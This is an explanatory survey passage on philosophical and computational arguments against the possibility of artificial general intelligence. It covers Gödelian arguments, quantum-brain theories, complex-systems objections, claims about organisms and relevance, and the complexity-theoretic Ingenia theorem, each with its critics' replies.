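Copeland and Shagrir see "not a shred of evidence" that even the strongest physical version of the thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it is too early to call it true. Their examples look nothing like a brain. Neurons work through chemistry and electricity, which scientists routinely simulate, so anyone who denies that a computer could simulate a brain needs a reason to think that brains contain something more exotic. The best-known reason given comes from mathematical logic.

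### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some true statement about arithmetic has no proof in the system.

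Gödel assigned numbers to sentences and proofs, which allowed him to construct a sentence about whole numbers, $G(F)$, that also means "this sentence has no proof in the system $F$". If $F$ could prove $G(F)$, it could also prove that this proof exists, so it would contradict itself. If $F$ is consistent, it therefore has no proof of $G(F)$, which makes $G(F)$ true.

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that minds cannot be machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues in these steps:

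1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a human mind.
2. The machine has a finite number of parts and kinds of operation, so someone could write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system $F$. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the ones that $F$ proves.
3. People can do arithmetic, so the machine can too. If it is consistent, it cannot produce $G(F)$.
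4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that $G(F)$ is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model after all.

Adding $G(F)$ to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true if the machine has a procedure for adding one Gödel sentence after another. Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replies that he only needs to beat whichever machine his opponent proposes as a model of the mind.

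The weak point is the claim that a person can see that $G(F)$ is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G(F)$ is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that $F$ can prove this conditional too. To assert $G(F)$ outright, the person must also know that $F$ is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent $F$ cannot prove its own consistency. If a person's reasoning were equivalent to $F$, she should expect to have the same limit.

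If engineers gave a mathematician a program that reproduced all her mathematical judgements and had a hundred trillion numerical settings, she could know that its Gödel sentence was true only if she knew that no combination of those settings would ever lead the program to endorse a contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a similar point in 1967. He thought Lucas had shown at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or any system that does is too complex for humans to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help to work out the sentence. They could help her write it down, but that would not be enough for her to know that it was true.

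Lucas also defends the assumption that people are consistent. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas people do not assert everything, and they usually withdraw one of two claims when they notice a conflict. He concludes that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the way a formal system can be. But a person may correct every contradiction she finds and still hold one that nobody has found. Lucas mentions that early set theory seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

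C. H. Whiteley, another philosopher, showed in 1962 that people face a similar limit. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas cannot say that it is true without contradicting himself, yet nobody would conclude that everyone else, who can see that it is true, has a kind of mind that he lacks.

### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he argues that if a formal system captured mathematicians' reasoning, they could inspect its axioms and rules one at a time and see that each was correct. They would then know that the system is sound, meaning it proves only truths, and could assert its Gödel sentence. Chalmers objects that although logicians can convert a program simulating a brain into axioms and rules, a single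 rule might then be as complicated as the brain itself.

Penrose's other argument in the 1994 book avoids this difficulty. Suppose a mathematician learns that $F$ captures her reasoning exactly. She is certain that her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that $F$ is sound. Let $F'$ be $F$ plus the statement "I am $F$". $F'$ is also sound, because it adds only a true statement to $F$. She can therefore see that its Gödel sentence $G(F')$ is true. But $F'$ now captures her reasoning, and $F'$ cannot prove $G(F')$. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that a formal system could capture her reasoning.

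Chalmers considers this version much better than Lucas's, but he traces the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty that she is sound. Write $B(A)$ for "the reasoner believes $A$ with complete certainty". Gödel's method provides a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it:

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G).$$

Suppose she believes $G$. She can notice that she believes it, so she believes $B(G)$. She can also deduce $\neg B(G)$ from $G$, so she believes a contradiction:

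$$B(G) \rightarrow B(\text{false}).$$

She can follow this reasoning herself. If she is certain that she never believes a contradiction, she concludes that she does not believe $G$. That conclusion is equivalent to $G$, so she now believes $G$, and therefore believes a contradiction.

This derivation does not require the reasoner to be a computer. It would also apply to an immaterial soul that could do arithmetic, draw logical conclusions and notice its own beliefs. Since certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction for any such reasoner, Penrose's contradiction is not evidence that human reasoning is uncomputable.

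Penrose replies to doubts about soundness by separating the mistakes that mathematicians make and correct from the truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this distinction too vague. Stern (2018), in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory can straightforwardly express Penrose's later argument. He constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature he calls pathological. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Gödelian arguments depend on the assumption that people can reason coherently about what they themselves know. This is doubtful because even the harmless-looking principle that whatever I know is true leads to paradox when added to arithmetic.

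Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel privately favoured the first possibility, but the theorem leaves both open.

Even a successful Gödelian argument would do little to rule out AGI. Lucas admits that the question machines fail is "rather niggling, even trivial", and that they might outperform people in nearly every other respect. A machine that could not prove one very long sentence of arithmetic could still practise law, learn Finnish and do research in chemistry. Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complex artefact might develop a mind, though he would then refuse to call it a machine.

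### Quantum processes in the brain

If mathematicians can do something that no computer can, their brains must contain a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum computing would not be enough, since Deutsch's quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine. Penrose therefore looked to a future theory of quantum gravity for such a process. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, known as Orch OR, the proteins enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several possible arrangements. An effect of gravity then reduces the superposition to one arrangement, which contributes to a moment of consciousness.

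Collisions with surrounding particles quickly destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-13}$ seconds. The brain processes relevant to thought take between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds. Even the longest-lived superposition would therefore last only one ten-billionth as long as the fastest of these processes, too briefly to influence it. Tegmark concluded that the parts of the brain involved in thinking behave like a classical system, and that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating them as one.

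Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2000) dispute the calculation in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* and argue that corrected decoherence times are in line with the relevant brain processes. According to *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), they accept Tegmark's result for whole neurons but not for microtubules, partly because he modelled waves travelling along the tubes, which is not the kind of superposition Orch OR requires. The same paper lists calculated decoherence times of $10^{-9}$ seconds for one kind of interaction between a microtubule and its surroundings and $10^{-16}$ seconds for another; even the longer time is only a millionth of a millisecond.

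All these figures come from theoretical models, so they cannot settle what happens in a living brain. But long-lived superpositions would not be enough for Orch OR. They would also have to affect how neurons behave, and Penrose concedes that the firing of neurons is a classical process. The reduction of the superposition would then have to do something uncomputable, and the main reason to expect that is the Gödelian argument. Even if Penrose were right on every point, engineers might still build AGI from devices that use the same physics. Chalmers notes that an artificial mind need not be a conventional computer.

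### Behaving intelligently and being conscious

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that this alone would give it a mind. In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, yet understands no Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

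Critics reply that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, book and room. Either way, Searle assumes that the room's answers are excellent, so his argument challenges the claim that the room understands or is conscious, but gives no reason to think that a machine must fail at any task. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside and measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. He separately argues that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would be conscious too. Searle's argument would count against AGI only if AGI were defined to require real understanding as well as the ability to do what people do.

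The same distinction matters for Orch OR, which is mainly a theory of consciousness. In his reply to Penrose, Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computation should.

### Cost, method and time

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently require much power. But a computer simulating a brain could need vastly more energy than the brain does. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with only two possible states, can require $2^{300}$ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A single neuron contains trillions of atoms. Under the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, a Turing machine could simulate all of them given enough time, but such an exact simulation would be impractical. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if a much coarser description, perhaps at the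 level of neurons and their connections, preserves everything that matters for behaviour.

The existence of brains also doesn't show how to build an artificial one. Emulation would copy a brain without anyone having to understand how it works, but other approaches need engineers to find a suitable program or a training method that produces one. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He doubted that people would write an AGI line by line, but he considered machine learning and artificial evolution possible routes. He also argues separately that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did.

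The argument from physics can't be used to predict when AGI might be built. It would have been just as good in 1850, before electronic computers existed, and it would still be good if nobody built an AGI for another thousand years.

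## Arguments that living systems cannot be captured by algorithms

Lucas and Penrose tried to find something that a brain can do and a computer cannot. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue against AGI on the grounds that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a mind for a computer to run. They are materialists, and their argument requires no exotic physics. According to *In Our Own Image* (2024), their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They published a defence of it in October 2026. They set a demanding standard for AGI, which must be able to take over complex tasks from people in natural surroundings.

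### Models and complex systems

Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce what the system does. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. They hold that mathematics can model such systems only partly, roughly and for limited purposes.

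"Complex" is a technical term here. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems. Their parts change over time, and so does their border with the surroundings. The parts play different roles and can switch between them, while several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside keeps these systems from settling down, and tiny differences in their starting state can grow into large ones. They are also non-ergodic, which is the feature that matters most for machine learning. The weather is a complex system, and nobody can forecast it a month ahead, even though NASA could steer a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away.

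### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic, roughly speaking, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor across players is

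$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05,$$

a gain of 5% a round. But a player who keeps betting will win about half the time, so her typical growth factor per round is

$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}=\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949,$$

a loss of about 5%. Suppose four players start with £100 each, and their two tosses come out in the four possible ways. They finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has 52 pence. A few enormously lucky players account for the difference.

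The bet shows that an average over many people can be a very poor guide to one person's future. But some non-ergodic processes can be modelled, since two numbers and a fair coin describe this one completely. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their case therefore depends on that lack of regularity, not on non-ergodicity alone.

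### From the bet to machine learning

The standard guarantees of machine learning hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings change too quickly for this condition to hold, so a system that does well on past data has no guarantee of doing well in the future. They apply this argument to conversation in particular, because each remark changes the context and the speakers' intentions. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes a passage from their book in which they say nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation.

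A trained system may succeed on new cases even without a guarantee that it will. A woman who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee that she can drive in Lisbon, but most of her skill will carry over. How much a system's performance drops depends on how far the new cases differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the task. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires differences large enough to make every trainable system fail, and statistical learning theory does not imply that the differences are that large.

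### The universal approximation theorem

Defenders of neural networks often cite a theorem from around 1989 by George Cybenko and, independently, by Kurt Hornik and colleagues. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error $\varepsilon$, however small. The theorem guarantees that some network with a single hidden layer,

$$g(x)=C\,\sigma(Ax+b),$$

stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere in the region. Here $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain the adjustable numbers, and $\sigma$ is the fixed curve inside each unit, which can be any continuous curve that isn't a polynomial. Each unit adds a bend to the output, and enough bends can trace any continuous shape. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network could apparently represent it.

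Landgrebe and Smith answer that training may never find suitable weights, even if they exist. They add that the universal approximation theorem covers only a bounded region, so a network that closely matches a wave between 0 and 10 may be far off at 1,000. They also object that the theorem requires a fixed function, whereas the right response in human life keeps changing.

They are right that the theorem cannot show AGI to be feasible. Their point about fixed functions is weaker. The right answer to "Shall we go?" changes during an evening because of what has happened. A network that receives the evening's history as part of its input can follow the same rule throughout and still give different answers at nine and at midnight. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can produce a good rule of this kind.

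They also argue from physics that simulating a brain exactly would require the equations and starting state of about $10^{26}$ particles, and of the surroundings too. Even then, they say, the simulation would follow only one path through an open world and could not predict that world. But intelligence doesn't require predicting the world, since the person whose brain was simulated couldn't do so either.

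### Is it impossible, or does nobody know how?

The computer scientist William Rapaport thinks the book conflates the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics could ever do it. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim and compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine would violate known laws of physics, but they cite no law that AGI would violate. They also do not derive a contradiction from the existence of AGI, as Turing did from the existence of a program that could tell whether any given program will stop.

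Landgrebe and Smith argue that the necessary mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still say they "do not think" the human mind can create such mathematics, even with the help of optimisation algorithms. This opinion about the limits of human ingenuity may turn out to be right, but they have not proved it.

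Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. A balloonist can fly without tracking the atoms in the balloon. Self-driving cars would be worth having if they crashed less often than human drivers, even if nobody could prove them safe. People miss puns and panic in emergencies, but they are still considered intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on models having to be perfect. The book's definition supports them on this point, since it counts a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. In their view, nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem at the first attempt. Neither side can say how accurate a model would have to be for AGI.

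### Does an engineer have to model a human being?

According to the book, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Rapaport compares this to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

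Simon also distinguishes copying an individual from producing another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say which houses a particular hurricane will hit next week, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Likewise, a program that fails to predict a particular woman's decisions might still make decisions as intelligent as hers. The program might not even resemble a human. Drum machines of the 1980s couldn't reproduce a human drummer's tiny variations in timing, but musicians still made music with them.

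Landgrebe and Smith's broader reason for insisting on models is that engineers must be able to predict what their product will do. Machine learning doesn't fit this requirement well, because its engineers specify a network and a training procedure exactly but have no equations for the abilities that result. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as a huge implicit model. In that sense every program needs a model, but training can supply one that no human could have written, and the question is how good such models can get. Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models already capture parts of human behaviour, such as mostly correct syntax.

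### Would the argument rule out brains?

A thirty-year-old woman has been awake for roughly 600 million seconds. Everything she has learned came from that time, and everything she inherited came from her ancestors' past, which was also finite. If a finite past could never prepare a system for an open future, she would be as unprepared as a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and that this is what they call intelligence. But this names the ability without explaining it. A plumber who fixes a leak unlike any she has seen is using twenty years of experience with other leaks. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith must also accept that some physical mechanism produces her response. If the mechanism works without an adequate model of the world, a machine might not need one either. They can still say that nobody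 will ever build the mechanism, but that depends on their earlier claim that engineers would have to model a brain.

Simon questions how well people cope with complex systems. People don't know whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella. Humans don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, nobody has shown that computers can't do the same. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but deny that it is theirs.

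### What they said machines could not do

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They describe computers that answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and persistently fail to understand puns. They also wrote that nobody would ever engineer machines with human social and ethical capabilities. Elsewhere they named looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler wittily as abilities machines would lack. In 2026 they added practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind everyday behaviour, for which they think no training data could exist. They also predicted that tests with constantly renewed questions would show that machines cannot cope with symbol sequences absent from their training data.

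Some of this now looks wrong. GPT-4.5 passed Turing's imitation game, although a few minutes of chat are a much easier test than a long friendship. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 was a long sequence of symbols absent from anyone's training material. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that it recombined familiar patterns, but they would then need a way to identify truly new problems before a machine solves them. Otherwise, no success could count against their argument. The playground example differs because it also requires a body, and a machine's results in mathematics are little evidence of whether it can be trusted to look after toddlers.

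### Uses that no list contains

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from how organisms improvise. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with goals. A person can use a screwdriver to turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, because the uses depend on goals and situations that keep changing. They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper doesn't reveal that its corners will break a coconut.

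They say that an algorithm works only with the categories and rules its designers gave it, directly or indirectly. They compare this to building with Lego. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but someone with sticky tape and a knife can make things that the rules of Lego don't cover.

Suppose a robot has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. It might bump into the block and register a hard, sharp corner. But it will also register thousands of other facts, such as that the block moved to the left, and it has no way to determine which of them matter. If opening a coconut requires several discoveries together, the robot gets no sign of progress until the nut cracks, so it can only rely on luck. A programmer could supply the facts that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable.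 The robot could then deduce the answer, but Roli and colleagues would not count this as discovering a new use.

A program doesn't need a list of uses, though, if it can predict how an object will behave. A finite grammar can generate infinitely many English sentences, even though nobody can list them all. Similarly, a robot with a rough simulation of solid objects could simulate thousands of collisions and find that the engine block cracks coconuts, without an entry for "nutcracker" in its program. Roli and colleagues would reply that shape and hardness were among the robot's categories from the start. But in that sense a person can't find a new use for the block either, because its physical properties determine everything she could do with it.

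One objection to these arguments is that deep learning finds categories nobody programmed. The reply is that designers still choose the training set-up and the function the system maximises, so the system has no goals of its own and nothing matters to it. However, natural selection favoured only traits that helped animals leave descendants, and it still produced people who want other things, such as to finish a crossword. A narrow criterion of success can evidently produce creatures with many other goals.

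Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable by any Turing machine, but they don't identify a physical process that a computer could not simulate. They compare their result to Gödel's theorem because any given formal model will miss some behaviour, though someone can always extend the model to include it. This is a weaker claim than non-computability, and it is compatible with a machine that keeps extending its own model as people do.

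### Relevance and being alive

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) puts more weight than in earlier work on what living things are, and argues that organisms differ from algorithms in three ways. Organisms build and maintain themselves, which gives them a goal that nobody assigned, staying alive. Their physical and symbolic sides are inseparable, whereas engineers keep software separate from hardware. They also live in a "large world" of scarce, ambiguous and misleading information, while an algorithm's "small world" contains only well-defined problems.

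Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, build on the last of these. Before a creature can reason about a situation, it has to pick out the few features that matter, and these depend on the creature. A single-celled paramecium, for example, has to drill through water as if it were thick syrup, while a porpoise has to deal with the water's flow. Jaeger and colleagues argue that only a being that can die has anything at stake, so only a living being can find anything relevant.

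Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, argues the opposite, that life is inherently computational. On this account, open-ended evolution requires a device of the kind John von Neumann described, which builds copies of itself from instructions and is necessarily also a Turing machine. If this is right, a system can both build itself and compute, but it would not follow that everything an organism does is computation.

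Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between simulating a cognitive process and claiming that the process *is* a computation, and they call only the second a category mistake. If AGI is defined by ability, a good enough simulation might qualify. Unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, a simulated translator produces translations that people can use. Rapaport makes the same point about cognition in general, because its products are information. Jaeger allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks. He denies that they will have general intelligence, but his definition of it includes setting one's own goals, which he thinks only living things can do.

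Both papers leave open some route to AGI. Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the current algorithmic frame" of research and mention robots made from living cells as a possible way around it. Jaeger considers AGI extremely unlikely within that framework and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory.

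## Arguments that learning human-level intelligence takes too much computation

Landgrebe and Smith think engineers will never have enough data or mathematics to model a human mind. The cognitive scientist van Rooij and her colleagues argue that even perfect data on demand would not be enough. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but argue that finding a suitable program by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time with any learning method.

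### How problems outgrow computers

Suppose that one method needs $n^3$ steps to solve a problem with $n$ parts, and another needs $2^n$ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take this long:

| Parts ($n$) | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A millionth of a second | A millionth of a second |
| 50 | About a ten-thousandth of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | A thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

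On a computer a thousand times faster, the $n^3$ method could handle ten times as many parts in the same time, but the $2^n$ method could handle only about ten more. Growth like $n^3$ is polynomial and growth like $2^n$ is exponential. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time.

Computer scientists rarely prove outright that a problem is intractable. More often they show that it is at least as hard as another problem that nearly everyone believes is intractable. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the technique with a child who has to colour a map with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. Her mother has to fit meetings, shopping and dental appointments into a week. Suppose the mother finds a quick way to turn any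 scheduling problem into a map, and to turn a correctly coloured map back into a schedule. If colouring maps were always easy, scheduling would be easy too, so if scheduling is hard, colouring maps must also be hard. Mathematicians have found translations of this kind between many problems.

Scheduling and colouring a map with three colours are NP-hard problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and a quick method for any NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) still treated it as an open question in June 2026. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that arguments about learning rely on this conjecture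 and on a related one, that methods that make random choices cannot solve these problems quickly either. A proof that learning a mind is NP-hard would therefore show that it is intractable only if these conjectures are true.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail. She can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists.

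To state her task mathematically, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation $s$ as a string of $n$ binary digits and each behaviour $b$ as a string of $m$ digits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$. The examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the version of it for situations of length $n$. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program no longer than $K$, the limit of her computer's memory. When the program runs, it carries out an algorithm $A$, which responds to situation $s$ with the behaviour $A(s)$. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, she must end up with a program for which

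$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the share of all behaviours that are human-like, which is how often random guessing would succeed. The program has to beat guessing by $\epsilon(n)$.

This requirement is very weak, because $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ only have to be "non-negligible", meaning that each is at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large. Suppose situations are 1,000 digits long, $d=2$, and one behaviour in four is human-like. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program would pass if it succeeded 25.0001% of the time. She could also fail to find such a program on nearly every attempt and still meet the requirement.

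### The Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a supply of random examples, each consisting of a string $x$ of $n$ digits and a single digit $y$, along with a size limit $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no longer than $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ every time, or no program of that length, however slow, is right more often than

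$$\tfrac12+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{c}}},$$

where $c$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For $c=\tfrac12$ and strings of 10,000 digits, the second term is about $10^{-30}$, so these programs are hardly better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which half of the promise is true.

Perfection and chance sound easy to tell apart. But a message in a good code looks like random digits to anyone who doesn't have the key, even though a short program with the key could read it perfectly. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use his result as follows:

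1. Suppose that some learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string $x$ as a situation and each digit $y$ as the behaviour, and set $K$ equal to $k$.
3. Run the learning method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
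5. This procedure would almost always give the right answer in polynomial time. If Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such procedure exists, so the learning method can't exist either.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. They infer that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one complete human capacity such as language or reasoning. They consider current systems at best "decoys", which look human in casual tests but are "wrong in exponentially many situations".

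They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently learn each part and efficiently join the parts, they would have an efficient way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the argument in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a warning to psychologists against using AI systems as stand-ins for people or as theories of the mind. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, but they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on narrow, well-defined tasks.

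### Whose behaviour is it?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which an efficient program could draw examples. Step 2 relabels arbitrary strings as situations and arbitrary digits as behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those strings, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

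The theorem does hold if Dr. Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution. But then it means only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples, which computer scientists have known, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. It does not follow that no efficient method can learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics doesn't change, because the proof doesn't use any feature of human behaviour. The same reasoning would therefore imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well.

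Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. But Guerzhoy gives an even simpler example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for pictures of any size, yet the substitution works just as well.

He also compares the argument to a mistake about SAT, one of the best-known NP-hard problems. A case of SAT is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of several things to be true, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. For example, a dinner host might need at least one of Anna, Ben and Carla to come, and at least one of Ben, Dev and Ella to stay away. If Anna can't come, the host still has to try both Ben and Carla, and each choice affects other conditions. With many guests, the number of combinations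 becomes enormous.

In 2-SAT, each condition offers at most two alternatives. If the host needs Anna or Ben and Anna can't come, then Ben must. That may force another decision, and so on. The host only has to follow these chains and check whether, for any one guest, coming would force staying away and staying away would force coming. This takes little time even for a huge guest list. Every case of 2-SAT is also a case of SAT, so a particular list of conditions is not necessarily hard just because SAT is hard in general. Likewise, the difficulty of learning arbitrary rules does not imply that human behaviour is difficult to learn.

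This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's perfect data and low bar make the theorem a cautious underestimate of the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier in those two ways, but they may have made it much harder by replacing human behaviour with arbitrary rules. Guerzhoy notes that they attach importance to requiring that an efficient program be able to generate the examples. But this requirement still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, such as strings of words that no person would say.

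The draft of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* cites the 2024 theorem as established and does not discuss this objection. The published version is slightly more cautious, saying that AI systems cannot "realistically" approximate human cognition, where the draft said "possibly". This change does not repair the proof, which still lacks a reason to think that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

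### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is tractable. A valid proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some feature that makes it hard to learn, and nobody has such a description.

One possible argument starts from the fact that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results are extremely hard to predict. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns a message into a short string of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from the string. If a person computed hashes by hand, a machine that saw only the messages and the resulting strings would probably never learn to predict the person's answers.

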